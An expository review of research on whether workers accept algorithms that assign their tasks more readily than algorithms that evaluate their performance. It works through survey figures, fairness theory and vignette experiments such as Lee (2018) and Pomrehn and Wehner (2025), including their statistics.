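# Acceptance of algorithms that evaluate work and algorithms that assign it

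## Assigning work, evaluating work and how acceptance is measured

Algorithmic management is the use of software to make or carry out decisions about workers that managers used to make. Most early research on it concerned ride-hailing and delivery apps, which match workers to jobs without a human dispatcher, but employers now use it in warehouses, hospitals, shops and offices too. The European Commission, in *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025), described it as "the automatic allocation or evaluation of work", which are two rather different tasks.

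Task assignment means deciding which worker does which job, and when. When a warehouse picker finishes collecting one order from the shelves, software can choose the next without a supervisor and show the aisle, shelf and number of units on a handheld scanner. Performance evaluation means judging how well a worker has done the job, whether or not pay or promotion depends on the judgment. In a call centre, software can process the recording of every call and score the agent on, for example, call length, use of required phrases and tone of voice.

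Researchers often conclude that people accept software that assigns their work but resist software that evaluates it, though a surprising amount of the evidence cited for this doesn't compare the two. The conclusion is appealing because an order for shelf 14 is a matter of logistics, while a score of 62 is a judgment of the person.

### How common each use is

The broadest figures come from a telephone survey by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Between October 2024 and January 2025, interviewers called random mobile numbers and questioned 70,316 people of working age across all 27 EU countries. The Commission published the results in October 2025 in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, by Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues.

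| What workers reported | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|
| A device automatically allocates their shifts or rosters | 24% |
| A device automatically allocates their tasks | 21% |
| They must follow automated instructions | 10% |
| A device sets the speed of their work | 5% |
| They automatically receive points, prizes or stars for performance | 13% |
| An automatic leaderboard or dashboard ranks them against colleagues | 12% |
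| Their shifts could be cancelled automatically over a low score | 7% |
| Online customer ratings determine which tasks or shifts they get | 4% |

One worker can appear in several rows, so the shares can't be added to get a total. Still, assignment looks roughly twice as common as evaluation.

That ratio is less reliable than it looks, because the survey's wording probably led it to overcount algorithmic assignment and miss some algorithmic evaluation. Interviewers asked whether respondents had their tasks or shifts "automatically allocated" through a computer, a phone, an app or something similar. Someone whose manager draws up the roster by hand and posts it in an app could reasonably answer yes. No question asked outright whether software scores the respondent's performance. If software scored all of a call-centre agent's calls, but the agent saw no leaderboard, won no stars and risked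 no shifts, the survey would not record the scoring. An agent who didn't know about the scoring couldn't report it however the question was worded.

The figures depend even more on definitions. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues compare their results with an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, in which 79% of firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain used algorithmic management. That survey counted firms instead of workers and included tools that only record working hours or completed tasks.

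The data only partly separate the two uses. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together, and identified two clusters that they call algorithmic direction and algorithmic evaluation. Automatic shifts and instructions clearly belong to the first cluster, and rankings and rewards to the second. Work speed belongs about equally to both. The question about customer ratings combines the two uses, because it describes an evaluation that decides the next assignment. Many workplaces also have both uses. Among the 69 call-centre workers in the sample, 32% reported automatic rankings, compared with 12% of all workers, and 35% reported automatic task allocation, compared with 21%. The call-centre percentages are rough because the group is small.

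Early evidence also suggests that assignment may not be the harmless use. Using the same survey, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that the practices most strongly linked to reduced discretion and more intense work were those that direct how and how fast people carry out tasks. These are correlations, and directing how and how fast people work is not quite the same as deciding who does which job. But the scanner that gives a warehouse picker the next order often sets the pace as well, and the picker has no particular reason to separate the two when judging it.

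### What makes a decision seem fair

Most studies of acceptance borrow their measures from organisational justice, a field of psychology that has studied fairness at work for decades. *Organizational Justice* (Colquitt, 2012) reviews the field's basic finding that people judge whether a decision was fair as well as whether they liked it, and that these judgements differ. A picker can dislike a heavy order and still think it was fair to get it.

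The field divides fairness into three kinds. Distributive justice is the perceived fairness of who gets what. Its most widely used formulation is the equity rule of the psychologist J. Stacy Adams, under which people compare the ratio of what they get to what they put in with the same ratio for somebody else:

$$\frac{\text{own outcomes}}{\text{own inputs}} = \frac{\text{other's outcomes}}{\text{other's inputs}}$$

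When the two sides match, the worker sees equity. Equality or need can be the standard instead, for instance where group harmony matters most. In assignment, the outcomes are the jobs themselves, since some orders are heavy and some shifts are on Sunday. In evaluation, the outcome is the rating and whatever depends on it.

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how a decision is made. *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (Robert, Pierce and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dismissed worker's appeal, which seems fairer if it goes to a third party than if it goes to the supervisor who dismissed them. Interactional justice is the perceived fairness of how a person is treated while a decision is made, including the respect they are shown and the explanation they are given.

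Explanation has a special role because it informs the other judgments. *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage": Perceptions of Justice in Algorithmic Decisions* (2018) describes how an account of the system's logic lets people assess whether the procedure is just, which may in turn shape their view of the outcome. An agent who sees only a score of 62 can't make that assessment.

The standard checklist for judging procedures comes from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who named six criteria around 1980. The table applies them to the picker's scanner and the call-scoring software. The verdicts are predictions based on how such systems usually work, and a particular employer's system could be better or worse.

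| Criterion | What it demands | Software that assigns orders | Software that scores calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same rule for everyone, stable over time | Likely to pass | Likely to pass between agents; fails if the employer changes the formula unannounced |
| Bias suppression | No favouritism or prejudice | Likely to pass, as the software has no friends on the shift | Doubtful: it may handle some accents badly, and customer ratings carry customers' prejudices |
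| Accuracy | Complete and correct information | Likely to pass where stock and location data are good | Likely to fail, since much of good service leaves no trace in the data |
| Correctability | A way to appeal and undo mistakes | Often fails, but a bad order is soon over | Often fails, and a wrong score stays on file |
| Representativeness | A hearing for the people affected | Fails unless pickers can state preferences | Fails unless agents can explain what happened on the call |
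| Ethicality | Respect for basic moral standards | Seldom in question | In question where scoring needs intrusive monitoring |

Software that evaluates work and software that assigns it differ most in accuracy and in the consequences of an error. Neither takes anyone's views into account, so Leventhal's criteria give no reason to expect that workers will find assignment by software fair in every respect. The criteria suggest only that evaluation can go wrong in more ways.

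Human evaluators go wrong in these ways too. In 1986 the psychologist Jerald Greenberg asked managers to recall an especially fair or unfair performance evaluation they had received and name the most important factor in it. Other managers sorted the answers into categories, and a further group rated how important each category was. Colquitt recounts that the procedural factors that emerged included consistent standards, a chance to give input and the ability to challenge the result. People, not software, had evaluated all of these managers. A supervisor who listens to three calls a month and has a favourite on the team might well be less consistent and more biased than the software, and perhaps less accurate.

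A procedure can also meet a formal standard of fairness without seeming fair to the people under it. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) argues that people judge a system mainly against their own mental model of how it works, which is often incomplete or wrong. A system can therefore pass a statistical test, such as equal rates of good outcomes for different groups, and still strike workers as unjust. The paper's framework is at an early stage and has no data yet, but there is at least one good example of a gap between formal and perceived fairness, though in the unexpected direction.

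Semujanga and Parent-Rocheleau (2024), in *Time-Based Stress and Procedural Justice*, studied gig workers whose pay is calculated by a platform's software, partly from customer ratings. They applied Leventhal's criteria much as above. Customers often leave no rating, so the information is incomplete. Nobody checks the ratings for prejudice, workers can hardly contest a malicious one, and platforms change the rules without notice. They predicted that workers with more exposure to such pay systems would see less procedural justice. Among 962 gig workers, most of them in the United States, those with more exposure instead gave higher ratings of fairness, especially if they thought the system was transparent. They also reported more stress about time. Workers may see a fixed formula as fair simply because it is a formula, or those who found it unfair may have already left. The survey can't separate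 these explanations, and it had no group whose pay was decided by a human.

### Why the test needs four cells

Suppose people in a survey rate the fairness of AI evaluation of employees at 4.1 out of 7. That rating alone doesn't show what they think of AI, because many people dislike being evaluated by anyone and might have given a human boss 4.1 as well. Adding a rating for AI assignment of work, say 5.0, doesn't settle the question. The difference of 0.9 could mean that people object to being evaluated by AI in particular, or only that they prefer being assigned work to being evaluated, whoever does it.

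A proper test has four cells: a human assigns, an algorithm assigns, a human evaluates, an algorithm evaluates. Write $H$ for the average rating when a human decides and $A$ for the average when an algorithm makes the same decision. The human–algorithm gap for each task is then

$$G_{\text{assign}} = H_{\text{assign}} - A_{\text{assign}}, \qquad G_{\text{eval}} = H_{\text{eval}} - A_{\text{eval}}$$

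and the task difference is

$$D = G_{\text{eval}} - G_{\text{assign}}.$$

Suppose that, alongside the invented ratings above, people give human assignment 5.4 and human evaluation 4.5. Both gaps are then 0.4 and $D$ is zero. People like the algorithm slightly less than a human for both tasks, and they like evaluation less than assignment, whoever does it. If human evaluation gets 5.3 instead, the gap for evaluation is 1.2 and $D$ is 0.8. Only this second pattern supports the common answer, even though the algorithm ratings are the same in both.

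$D$ can be positive even if people prefer the algorithm for both tasks, as long as they prefer it less for evaluation. A positive $D$ also doesn't establish algorithm aversion, which is a preference for a human decision-maker over an algorithm that does as well or better. If the human would judge better, preferring the human is reasonable. The comparison also has to hold the result constant, because comparing a harsh score from an algorithm with a kind one from a manager would measure reactions to the score rather than to who gave it.

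The task difference, $D$, is harder to estimate precisely than either gap because it is calculated from four averages instead of two, and each average has sampling error. With 100 separate people in each cell and a typical spread of ratings (a standard deviation of 1.5 points), the standard error is about 0.21 for a gap and 0.30 for $D$. A study of that size could easily miss a true $D$ of half a point. Measuring $D$ as precisely as a simple two-cell study measures one gap takes four times as many participants. To show that the two gaps differ, a study has to test $D$ itself, because a statistically significant gap for evaluation and a nonsignificant one for assignment aren't yet evidence of a difference.

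### Opinions, experience and behaviour

The results of even a flawless four-cell design depend on who takes part. The cheapest method is a vignette experiment, in which participants read randomly varied descriptions of an imagined situation ("a manager decides…", "an algorithm decides…") and rate them for fairness or for trust, which in several of these studies means the belief that the decision-maker will decide well. Random variation lets researchers attribute differences in the ratings to differences in the descriptions, which is why vignettes supply most of the four-cell evidence. But the participants have nothing at stake and must guess how they would feel, and some researchers argue that they guess wrong. Opinion surveys have the same weakness and usually lack the random variation.

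People who have been subject to a decision can rate it from experience instead of guessing how they would react. A warehouse picker who has used a scanner for six months knows things about it that no vignette mentions. But these ratings can miss workers who have already quit. They also rarely come with a matched group under a human manager, and workers who have only had one kind of boss have little to compare it with. Workers may also give higher ratings because they have got used to the system.

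Acceptance can also be measured by behaviour, such as effort, quitting, protest and attempts to trick the system. Robert and colleagues summarise earlier research in which workers who felt unfairly treated often put in less effort or left, so perceived unfairness should affect what people do. The best evidence on behaviour comes from field experiments, which randomly vary conditions for workers at their actual jobs. But behaviour is also hard to interpret, because people who need the wage stay in jobs they think unjust, and an agent who works harder under a scoring system may have accepted it or may be afraid of it.

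## The 2018 experiment that compared four management decisions

Min Kyung Lee's *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018) reports a vignette experiment with all four cells and four others. Lee, then at Carnegie Mellon University, collected the data in September 2016 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do short tasks. Of the 321 people who responded, Lee dropped 93, most for failing attention checks. The remaining 228 lived in the United States, had an average age of 36 and each earned a dollar for about six minutes' work.

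Each participant read one of eight short stories. Four described a decision made by a manager, and the other four described the same decisions made by an algorithm. Each story had slightly fewer than 30 readers on average, which is a small sample.

### The four decisions

In the assignment story, a manager or an algorithm at a factory sends employees to check machinery parts before they fail, using records of how often different parts have worn out. Chris, an employee, gets a particular part to check and does the maintenance on it. In the evaluation story, a manager or an algorithm at a customer service centre judges employees by analysing the content and tone of their calls. The manager or algorithm evaluates Jayln, an employee, from past recordings.

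The other two stories concern scheduling and hiring. Riley works in a coffee shop and has to come in one afternoon at a few hours' notice because customer numbers are rising. Alex applies for an engineering job at a technology company, where the manager or algorithm reviews thousands of applications and picks the best candidates to interview.

Participants whose scenario involved an algorithm first read in a short definition that a computer follows a set of rules and that this algorithm made decisions without human intervention. Lee deliberately did not tell them how the software worked, because workers usually know just as little about the software that manages them. Lee acknowledges, however, that a dictionary definition may have made algorithms sound neutral.

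After the story, participants rated how fair the decision was for the employee, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), and how much they trusted the manager or algorithm to make a good decision, also from 1 to 7. They also rated how happy, proud, angry or frustrated the employee would feel, and explained each answer in their own words.

Lee chose the four decisions to contrast "mechanical" skills, such as processing numbers to reach an objective measure, with "human" skills, such as subjective judgment and a sense of other people's emotions. To check that other people saw the tasks this way, Lee ran a pilot test in which 21 people rated who would do each task better, from 1 (the algorithm) to 3 (the manager), with 2 meaning both equally. Factory assignment averaged 1.4 and café scheduling 1.65, so people leaned towards the algorithm for both. Hiring averaged 2.5, and evaluation averaged 2.9,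 which means nearly everyone chose the manager. The labels therefore reflect what people believed about software in 2016, which may differ from what it could do.

Lee expected participants to trust the algorithm as much as the manager for the mechanical tasks and less for the human ones, hiring and evaluation. Yet Lee predicted that people would find the algorithm fairer than the manager for the human tasks, even while doubting its competence, because it would decide without the favouritism that a manager has plenty of room to show. Lee also expected people to react less emotionally to algorithmic decisions of every kind, because people don't think that an algorithm intends anything.

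### The ratings and the task difference

| Decision | Fairness, manager | Fairness, algorithm | Trust, manager | Trust, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory task assignment | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Café scheduling | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Hiring | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Call-centre evaluation | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

The results supported the prediction about trust but only part of the prediction about fairness. As Lee expected, participants didn't find the algorithm fairer than the manager for the mechanical tasks. Lee had also predicted that the algorithm would seem fairer for hiring and evaluation, but participants found it much less fair. The prediction about emotions was wrong, since participants expected Jayln to feel worse about an evaluation by software than about one by a manager.

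Participants had no particular objection to evaluation as such. They gave the manager 6.11 for evaluating Jayln and 6.21 for assigning work to Chris, which is practically the same. The human–algorithm gaps for fairness are

$$G_{\text{assign}} = 6.21 - 5.90 = 0.31, \qquad G_{\text{eval}} = 6.11 - 3.39 = 2.72$$

and the task difference is

$$D = 2.72 - 0.31 = 2.41.$$

That is 2.41 points on a scale that has only six points from end to end. Lee tested each of the four stories separately and gives no statistic for $D$, but the published standard errors are enough to estimate its uncertainty. They are 0.22 for the manager and 0.20 for the algorithm in both of these stories. Different people read each version, so the errors are independent and their squares add up:

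$$SE(D) = \sqrt{0.22^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.22^2 + 0.20^2} \approx 0.42$$

An approximate 95% confidence interval for $D$ therefore runs from 1.6 to 3.2 points. The same calculation for trust gives a task difference of 2.71, with an interval from 1.9 to 3.5. Cells this small are usually far too small to estimate a difference between two gaps, but here the difference is so large that the imprecision hardly matters.

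Averaging the factory story with the café scheduling story would also leave $D$ almost unchanged. Café scheduling is task assignment too, since it determines who works when, and its fairness gap is 0.35.

The readers of these stories accepted an algorithm that assigned work far more readily than one that evaluated it, so the common answer is right in this case. The versions with a manager instead of an algorithm rule out the possibility that the readers simply dislike evaluation.

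### Why "no significant difference" isn't equality

The data don't establish that people saw the algorithm and the manager as equally fair in the mechanical tasks, as Lee describes them. The assignment gap of 0.31 has a standard error of about 0.30, so its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.9. People might slightly prefer the algorithm, have no preference, or prefer the manager by almost a full point. A nonsignificant result means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and data from a small enough study are also compatible with large differences.

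An equivalence test checks whether two ratings are practically equal. The researcher decides beforehand how large a difference would still be negligible, then checks whether all the plausible values for the difference lie within that limit. If the limit is half a point, Lee's assignment result fails the test because the plausible values extend well beyond it in the manager's favor. With ratings this spread out, an experiment would need about 90 people per version to have an 80% chance of passing, even if the true difference were exactly zero.

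The same caution applies to trust, where the algorithm scored slightly higher than the manager for assignment. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reused the factory story in a larger study, and participants trusted an algorithm significantly less than a manager. The main result still holds, because even an assignment gap of 0.9, the top of Lee's interval for fairness, would be only a third of the gap for evaluation.

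### The reasons participants gave

Participants who gave the manager and the algorithm similar ratings often explained them differently. Those who read that a manager had assigned Chris his task mostly appealed to the manager's position. They reasoned that managers presumably hold their jobs because they're qualified, and that doing the assigned work is part of Chris's job. Participants who read about the algorithm wrote that it had no bias and would treat every employee by the same rules. Some didn't fully trust it because computers have glitches, or because a programmer might have built in a bias. Nobody who read about the manager mentioned that managers can make mistakes.

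The manager's authority also mattered in the human version of the evaluation story. Most participants thought that judging performance was the manager's responsibility and that the manager would know how to do it. Most of those who read about the algorithm doubted that software could judge a tone of voice or an interaction between two people. One pointed out that a couple of bad days could lower an excellent employee's score. Another thought the computer might make a mistake if the employee joked with a customer.

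A few participants did call the algorithmic evaluation fair because it followed rules and had no bias, the reasoning Lee had expected from most of them. But even they acknowledged that the algorithm had limits. Lee's prediction drew on two of Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure, consistency and the absence of bias. Participants seem to have cared more about a third, accuracy. An algorithm that treats everyone the same is still of little use to Jayln if it mishears people.

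Participants also raised objections unrelated to accuracy. Some thought it demeaning or disrespectful for a machine to evaluate a person. One, writing about the hiring story, imagined that Alex "would feel like a machine being chosen by a machine." A manager's decision, though, could be a form of recognition, and a couple of participants thought Chris might take pride in his manager's trust. Software can't give him that recognition. Some participants thought it would make his job easier, while others worried that he would feel watched.

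These explanations are suggestive, but participants gave them after the ratings, and people don't always know why they reacted as they did. Participants were also guessing at the feelings of a fictional employee. We can't tell from the answers how much of the 2.72-point gap comes from doubts about the software's ability and how much from the indignity. This matters to employers because better software might remove the doubts but not the indignity.

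### A bad decision from either boss

The café story got poor ratings whether a manager or an algorithm made the decision. In both cases, most participants thought it was unfair to call Riley in with so little warning. A manager who called Riley in scored 2.25 points lower on fairness than a manager who gave Chris a machine part to check. An algorithm that called Riley in scored only another 0.35 points lower, which is well within the margin of error.

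The algorithm scored 3.61 for scheduling and 3.39 for evaluation, so a researcher who asked only about algorithms would conclude that people object to the two about equally. The manager's scores, 3.96 for scheduling and 6.11 for evaluation, show that they were objecting to different things. Handing the evaluation back to a manager would make it seem much fairer. Giving Riley more notice might make the schedule seem fairer, but having a manager set it would hardly help.

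Some participants didn't treat scheduling as purely mechanical either. They complained that the algorithm probably didn't know how far Riley had to travel, what plans he had made or how much he had already worked that week. About half of those who read about the manager trusted him anyway, and some of them assumed, without any basis in the story, that he had weighed the interests of the business and the staff.

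### How well skill explains the gap

Lee proposes that people accept algorithms for tasks that seem to need mechanical skills and resist them for tasks that seem to need human ones. The results fit this well, because ranking the four stories by their pilot scores gives the same order as ranking them by their gaps in fairness or in trust.

| Decision | Pilot score (3 = manager does it better) | Fairness gap | Trust gap |
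|---|---|---|---|
| Factory task assignment | 1.40 | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| Café scheduling | 1.65 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Hiring | 2.50 | 1.58 | 1.82 |
| Call-centre evaluation | 2.90 | 2.72 | 2.52 |

The pilot had only 21 participants, but its ranking seems sound. In a separate study by Langer and colleagues, 397 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, compared computer systems with humans on thirteen tasks. They thought systems were better than people at making work schedules and clearly worse at evaluating job interviews.

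The experiment's weakness is that four stories give only four data points. Any other factor that rises in the same order would explain the gaps equally well, and the assignment and evaluation stories differ in many ways besides skill. The assignment story is set in a factory and uses records of worn-out machine parts, while the evaluation story is set in a call centre and uses recordings of the employee's own voice. Chris's assignment affects an afternoon of maintenance work, but Jayln's evaluation may put a job at risk. Readers also learn that nothing bad happened to Chris, but not how Jayln scored.

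None of these differences can explain $D$ by itself, because each is also present in the manager version. The manager who evaluates Jayln also goes through recordings, and participants rated that 6.11. A difference can explain the result only if it bothers people more when software is involved, as some of these might. A reader may picture a manager listening to a few calls and software listening to all of them, or may forgive a manager's mistake but not a computer's when a job is at stake. Because Jayln's score is missing, a reader can also imagine a reasonable score from the manager and a ridiculous one from the algorithm. The ratings would then partly reflect the imagined results and not just who produced them.

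Lee recognises the problem. The stories came from real workplaces, which made them realistic but left little control over how they differed. A better-controlled experiment would separate the skill a decision requires from what the decision is used for. For instance, software could evaluate factory workers by counting their completed repairs, and assign calls to agents by judging which of them sounds patient enough for an angry customer. If skill is what matters, people should accept the repair count and object to the call assignment. If people resent being judged by any machine, they should dislike the repair count as well.

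Lee also warns against relying on imagined decisions. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Lee and Su Baykal, people divided actual tasks and found an algorithm's division less fair than a human one.

### Objective and subjective tasks

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) offer a similar explanation in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*. Their experiments control the task better but study consumers instead of employees. They distinguish objective tasks, which involve countable or measurable facts, from subjective tasks, which are open to interpretation and depend on opinion or intuition. Across six experiments with more than 56,000 participants, nearly all of them Facebook users who saw an advertisement, people trusted and used algorithms more for tasks they considered objective.

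In one of the experiments, people rated their trust in algorithms and human experts for 26 tasks, and they trusted the human more in 77% of the tasks. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reproduces the list in order of perceived objectivity. Scheduling events ranks as more objective than predicting employee performance, and hiring and firing ranks just below that, so people sorted these tasks much as Lee's pilot participants did.

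The Facebook experiments measured clicks instead of opinions. In *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), a summary of their research, Castelo and colleagues report that 2.1% of people clicked on an advertisement for dating advice from a human, compared with 0.5% for dating advice from an algorithm. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%. The experiments share a weakness with Lee's stories, because dating and finance differ in many ways.

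Another of their experiments doesn't have that weakness. Participants predicted the future value of a stock index and could rely on an algorithm. Some of them had read that stock prices depend on objective numerical indicators, and others that feelings and intuition drive prices. On the researchers' measure of reliance, the first group scored 0.41 and the second 0.22. The index and the algorithm were the same, so the difference must come from what people believed about the task. The effect nearly disappeared (0.40 and 0.36) among participants who had read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a summary of the research, also describes an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice that drew more clicks when it told people that quantifiable data are the best way to choose a partner.

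This is good evidence that beliefs about a task can change how willing people are to rely on an algorithm, a causal step that Lee's comparison couldn't isolate. But nobody in these experiments was subject to a management decision. A call-centre agent can't ignore a score the way a consumer can ignore a stock tip. Predicting a stock index also doesn't involve judging the person who uses the prediction, so the experiment couldn't capture the indignity that some of Lee's participants described.

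Two other findings by Castelo and colleagues complicate the skill explanation. People trusted algorithms less when the stakes were higher, which could account for part of Lee's result. For subjective tasks, people were also less likely to believe that an algorithm outperformed humans, even when they saw evidence that it did. Accuracy statistics may therefore not persuade call centre workers to accept an algorithm.

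If objectivity is what matters, acceptance would depend on what the software measures rather than on whether it assigns work or evaluates it. Software can evaluate an agent by call length, which is easy to measure, or by tone of voice, which isn't. People might then accept software that counts calls, though they could still complain that it counts the wrong thing.

### Wider reviews and the age of the data

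Reviews that pool many experiments support the skill explanation only in part. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Jackson Lu, who co-wrote a 2025 meta-analysis, explains that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. The analysis covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Evaluating Jayln meets neither condition. Assigning Chris a machine part seems to barely meet both, so people should have preferred the algorithm for that task. Lee's trust ratings favor the algorithm very slightly, but the fairness ratings favor the human manager.

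A second meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It pooled 73 samples with 24,578 people and found that algorithms got worse ratings for justice and trust overall. It examined whether the type of task mattered, but the conditions it names as making a difference are the type of interaction and the extent of the decision. If skill usually mattered as much as it seems to in Lee's four stories, the type of task should have made a clear difference, unless the categories were too broad to show it. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no general preference for human work when people evaluated answers to objective and subjective questions about economics, but that experiment was about the quality of answers, not about evaluating anyone's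 performance.

Lee's numbers are also a decade old and unusually large. The evaluation gap for fairness is about 2.4 standard deviations. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, less than a tenth as large. They describe such resistance as changing quickly. Consumers aren't employees, so the gap for evaluation may really be exceptional. It may also be partly due to the scenario, in which 2016 software listens to a phone call and judges the tone. Lee expected people to revise their ideas of what only humans can do, as they already had for speech recognition, and thought that evaluation might eventually stop seeming like a human task. But Lee also suspected that people might still find it demeaning for a machine to assess them, however well it did so.

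## Later experiments that repeated the comparison

A later experiment reused two of Lee's four stories and got a very different result. In January 2025, Pomrehn and Wehner reported in *Employee Affective Reactions to Algorithmic Management* that German employees minded an algorithm that assigned work at least as much as one that evaluated it, and on one measure they minded assignment more.

A survey company recruited 393 people with jobs, using quotas to get a balanced sample. Pomrehn and Wehner dropped 39 who failed the checks, which left 354 with an average age of 45. Each of them read one of twelve stories, so a story had about 30 readers, as in Lee's experiment. The stories varied three things:

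- who made the decision, a manager or an AI
- what the decision was: assigning work, evaluating performance, or choosing who gets training (a story that Pomrehn and Wehner wrote themselves)
- how much the reader learned about the data behind it. The "high transparency" versions listed details such as speech rate, voice intensity and body movements.

In line with Lee's skill explanation, Pomrehn and Wehner expected an algorithm to do more harm in evaluation and training than in assignment.

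Participants answered two questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, about each of four reactions other than fairness and trust. The most important one here is the opportunity to perform, the chance to show what you know and can do. It comes from research on recruitment, where it consistently predicts whether applicants find a selection procedure fair. The second is emotional creepiness, an uneasy reaction to something unfamiliar and hard to predict. The other two are privacy concerns and the intention to quit.

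### The chance to show what you can do

Pomrehn and Wehner analysed the ratings with a regression, and its coefficients translate directly into the gaps defined earlier. Let $A$ be 1 if an algorithm decides and 0 if a manager does, and let $E$ be 1 for evaluation and 0 for assignment. Leaving out the terms for training and transparency, the model is

$$\text{rating} = b_0 + b_1 A + b_2 E + b_3 (A \times E).$$

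Switching from a manager to an algorithm changes the rating by $b_1$ for assignment and by $b_1 + b_3$ for evaluation. For the opportunity to perform, $b_1$ is −1.24 and $b_3$ is 0.45, so in the low-transparency stories

$$G_{\text{assign}} = 1.24, \qquad G_{\text{eval}} = 1.24 - 0.45 = 0.79, \qquad D = -0.45.$$

The task difference is negative, the reverse of Lee's result. For training, the corresponding interaction is 0.94, which leaves a gap of only 0.30.

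Working back from the coefficients and the overall averages gives approximate ratings for each of the low-transparency stories:

| Decision | Opportunity to perform, manager | Opportunity to perform, algorithm | Creepiness, manager | Creepiness, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | 4.18 | 2.94 | 1.75 | 2.20 |
| Choosing who gets training | 3.70 | 3.40 | 2.96 | 3.23 |
| Evaluating performance | 3.71 | 2.92 | 3.18 | 3.75 |

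The algorithm got almost the same rating for assignment (2.94) as for evaluation (2.92), so the negative $D$ comes entirely from the ratings of managers. People thought that a manager who assigns work gives them a very good chance to show their skills, and that a manager who evaluates them gives them a somewhat smaller one. This makes some sense, because a manager who picks a technician for a difficult repair has presumably noticed what the technician can do, and will notice again if the repair goes well. Software that sends the technician to a machine because a part is due for checking doesn't take skill into account. In evaluation, an agent whose calls are recorded has already had the chance to show some skill, whether a manager or an algorithm reviews them.

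The estimate of −0.45 is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.23, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to just below zero, and the p value is .049. Pomrehn and Wehner tested nine such interactions, three for each of three reactions. If none of the nine effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p value below .05 would still be more than one in three. They also chose their sample size to detect overall effects, not a difference between gaps. A repeat of the experiment might well find no task difference.

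The evidence for the training interaction is much stronger (p < .001). This interaction also contradicts the skill explanation, because Pomrehn and Wehner wrote the training story to involve more human skill than the assignment story.

This experiment gives weak evidence that $D$ is negative but fairly strong evidence against a large positive $D$, because the whole interval lies at or below zero. Lee's task difference for fairness was about two standard deviations. If evaluation by algorithm had reduced people's chance to perform much more than assignment by algorithm did, even an experiment this small should have detected it.

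### Evaluation is creepier whoever does it

Participants rated evaluation as much creepier than assignment, whether an algorithm or a manager did it. On a five-point scale, an algorithm that evaluates scored 3.75 and an algorithm that assigns scored 2.20. The gap between managers was nearly as large, at 1.43 points, so most of the gap that fits the common answer also appears without an algorithm. Using an algorithm instead of a manager added 0.57 points to evaluation and 0.45 to assignment. The difference of 0.12 is far from significant (p = .617), and its interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.6, so an algorithm might still add somewhat more creepiness to evaluation than to assignment.

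People also found the managers in the training story creepy, which is odd because managers ordinarily decide who goes on a course. Deciding this scored 1.21 points higher for creepiness than assigning work. One possible reason is that Lee's original assignment story concerns records of worn-out machine parts, whereas decisions about training and performance depend on information about the employee. If so, people were reacting to the use of personal data, and a story in which assignment also depends on such data might be just as creepy.

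Extra information about the data lowered ratings of the opportunity to perform by 0.47 points when a manager decided, an effect similar to that of using an algorithm. When an algorithm decided, the extra information lowered them by only 0.08 points. Pomrehn and Wehner had expected detail to hurt the algorithm. They conclude that the mere mention of an algorithm provokes a negative reaction, whatever else people learn about it. Another explanation may be that a manager who decides by measuring speech rate and voice intensity no longer seems much like a manager. Employers would have little reason to copy this form of transparency, because the gap between manager and algorithm narrowed in these stories only through worse ratings for the manager.

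The intention to quit was about half a point higher among people who read about an algorithm than among those who read about a manager. Pomrehn and Wehner attribute this mainly to creepiness and the lost opportunity to perform. In their regression, each extra point of creepiness goes with 0.50 points more intention to quit, and each lost point of opportunity with 0.21 more. Multiplying these by the algorithm's effects gives

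$$\text{assignment: } 0.45 \times 0.50 + 1.24 \times 0.21 \approx 0.49$$

$$\text{evaluation: } 0.57 \times 0.50 + 0.79 \times 0.21 \approx 0.45.$$

Algorithms that evaluate work and algorithms that assign it score about equally on the reaction that should worry an employer most. The calculation assumes that feeling creeped out makes people want to leave. But participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so someone who disliked the story could have rated it badly on everything.

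### Errors in the published results

Pomrehn and Wehner's text and tables do not match in several places. The text gives the same standardised coefficient, −.65, for nearly every significant effect. In the table, only the algorithm's effect on the opportunity to perform has that value, and the interaction with evaluation is +.24. The repeated value looks like a copying mistake.

In the text, Pomrehn and Wehner also count three hypotheses as confirmed although the interactions, all significant, have the opposite sign. They had expected an algorithm to cause a larger reduction in the opportunity to perform in evaluation than in assignment, in training than in assignment, and with high transparency than with low. The table is probably right, because the discussion section describes the same pattern and treats the results for training and evaluation as surprising.

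The privacy results are harder to interpret. In the table of correlations, people with higher privacy concerns were more inclined to quit, but in the regression they were less inclined. Recalculating the regression from the printed correlations gives privacy the opposite sign from the published coefficient. If privacy is instead negatively correlated with creepiness and the intention to quit, the recalculated coefficients come very close to the published ones. The most likely explanation is that a high score means people felt their privacy was respected, and that some minus signs are missing from the correlations.

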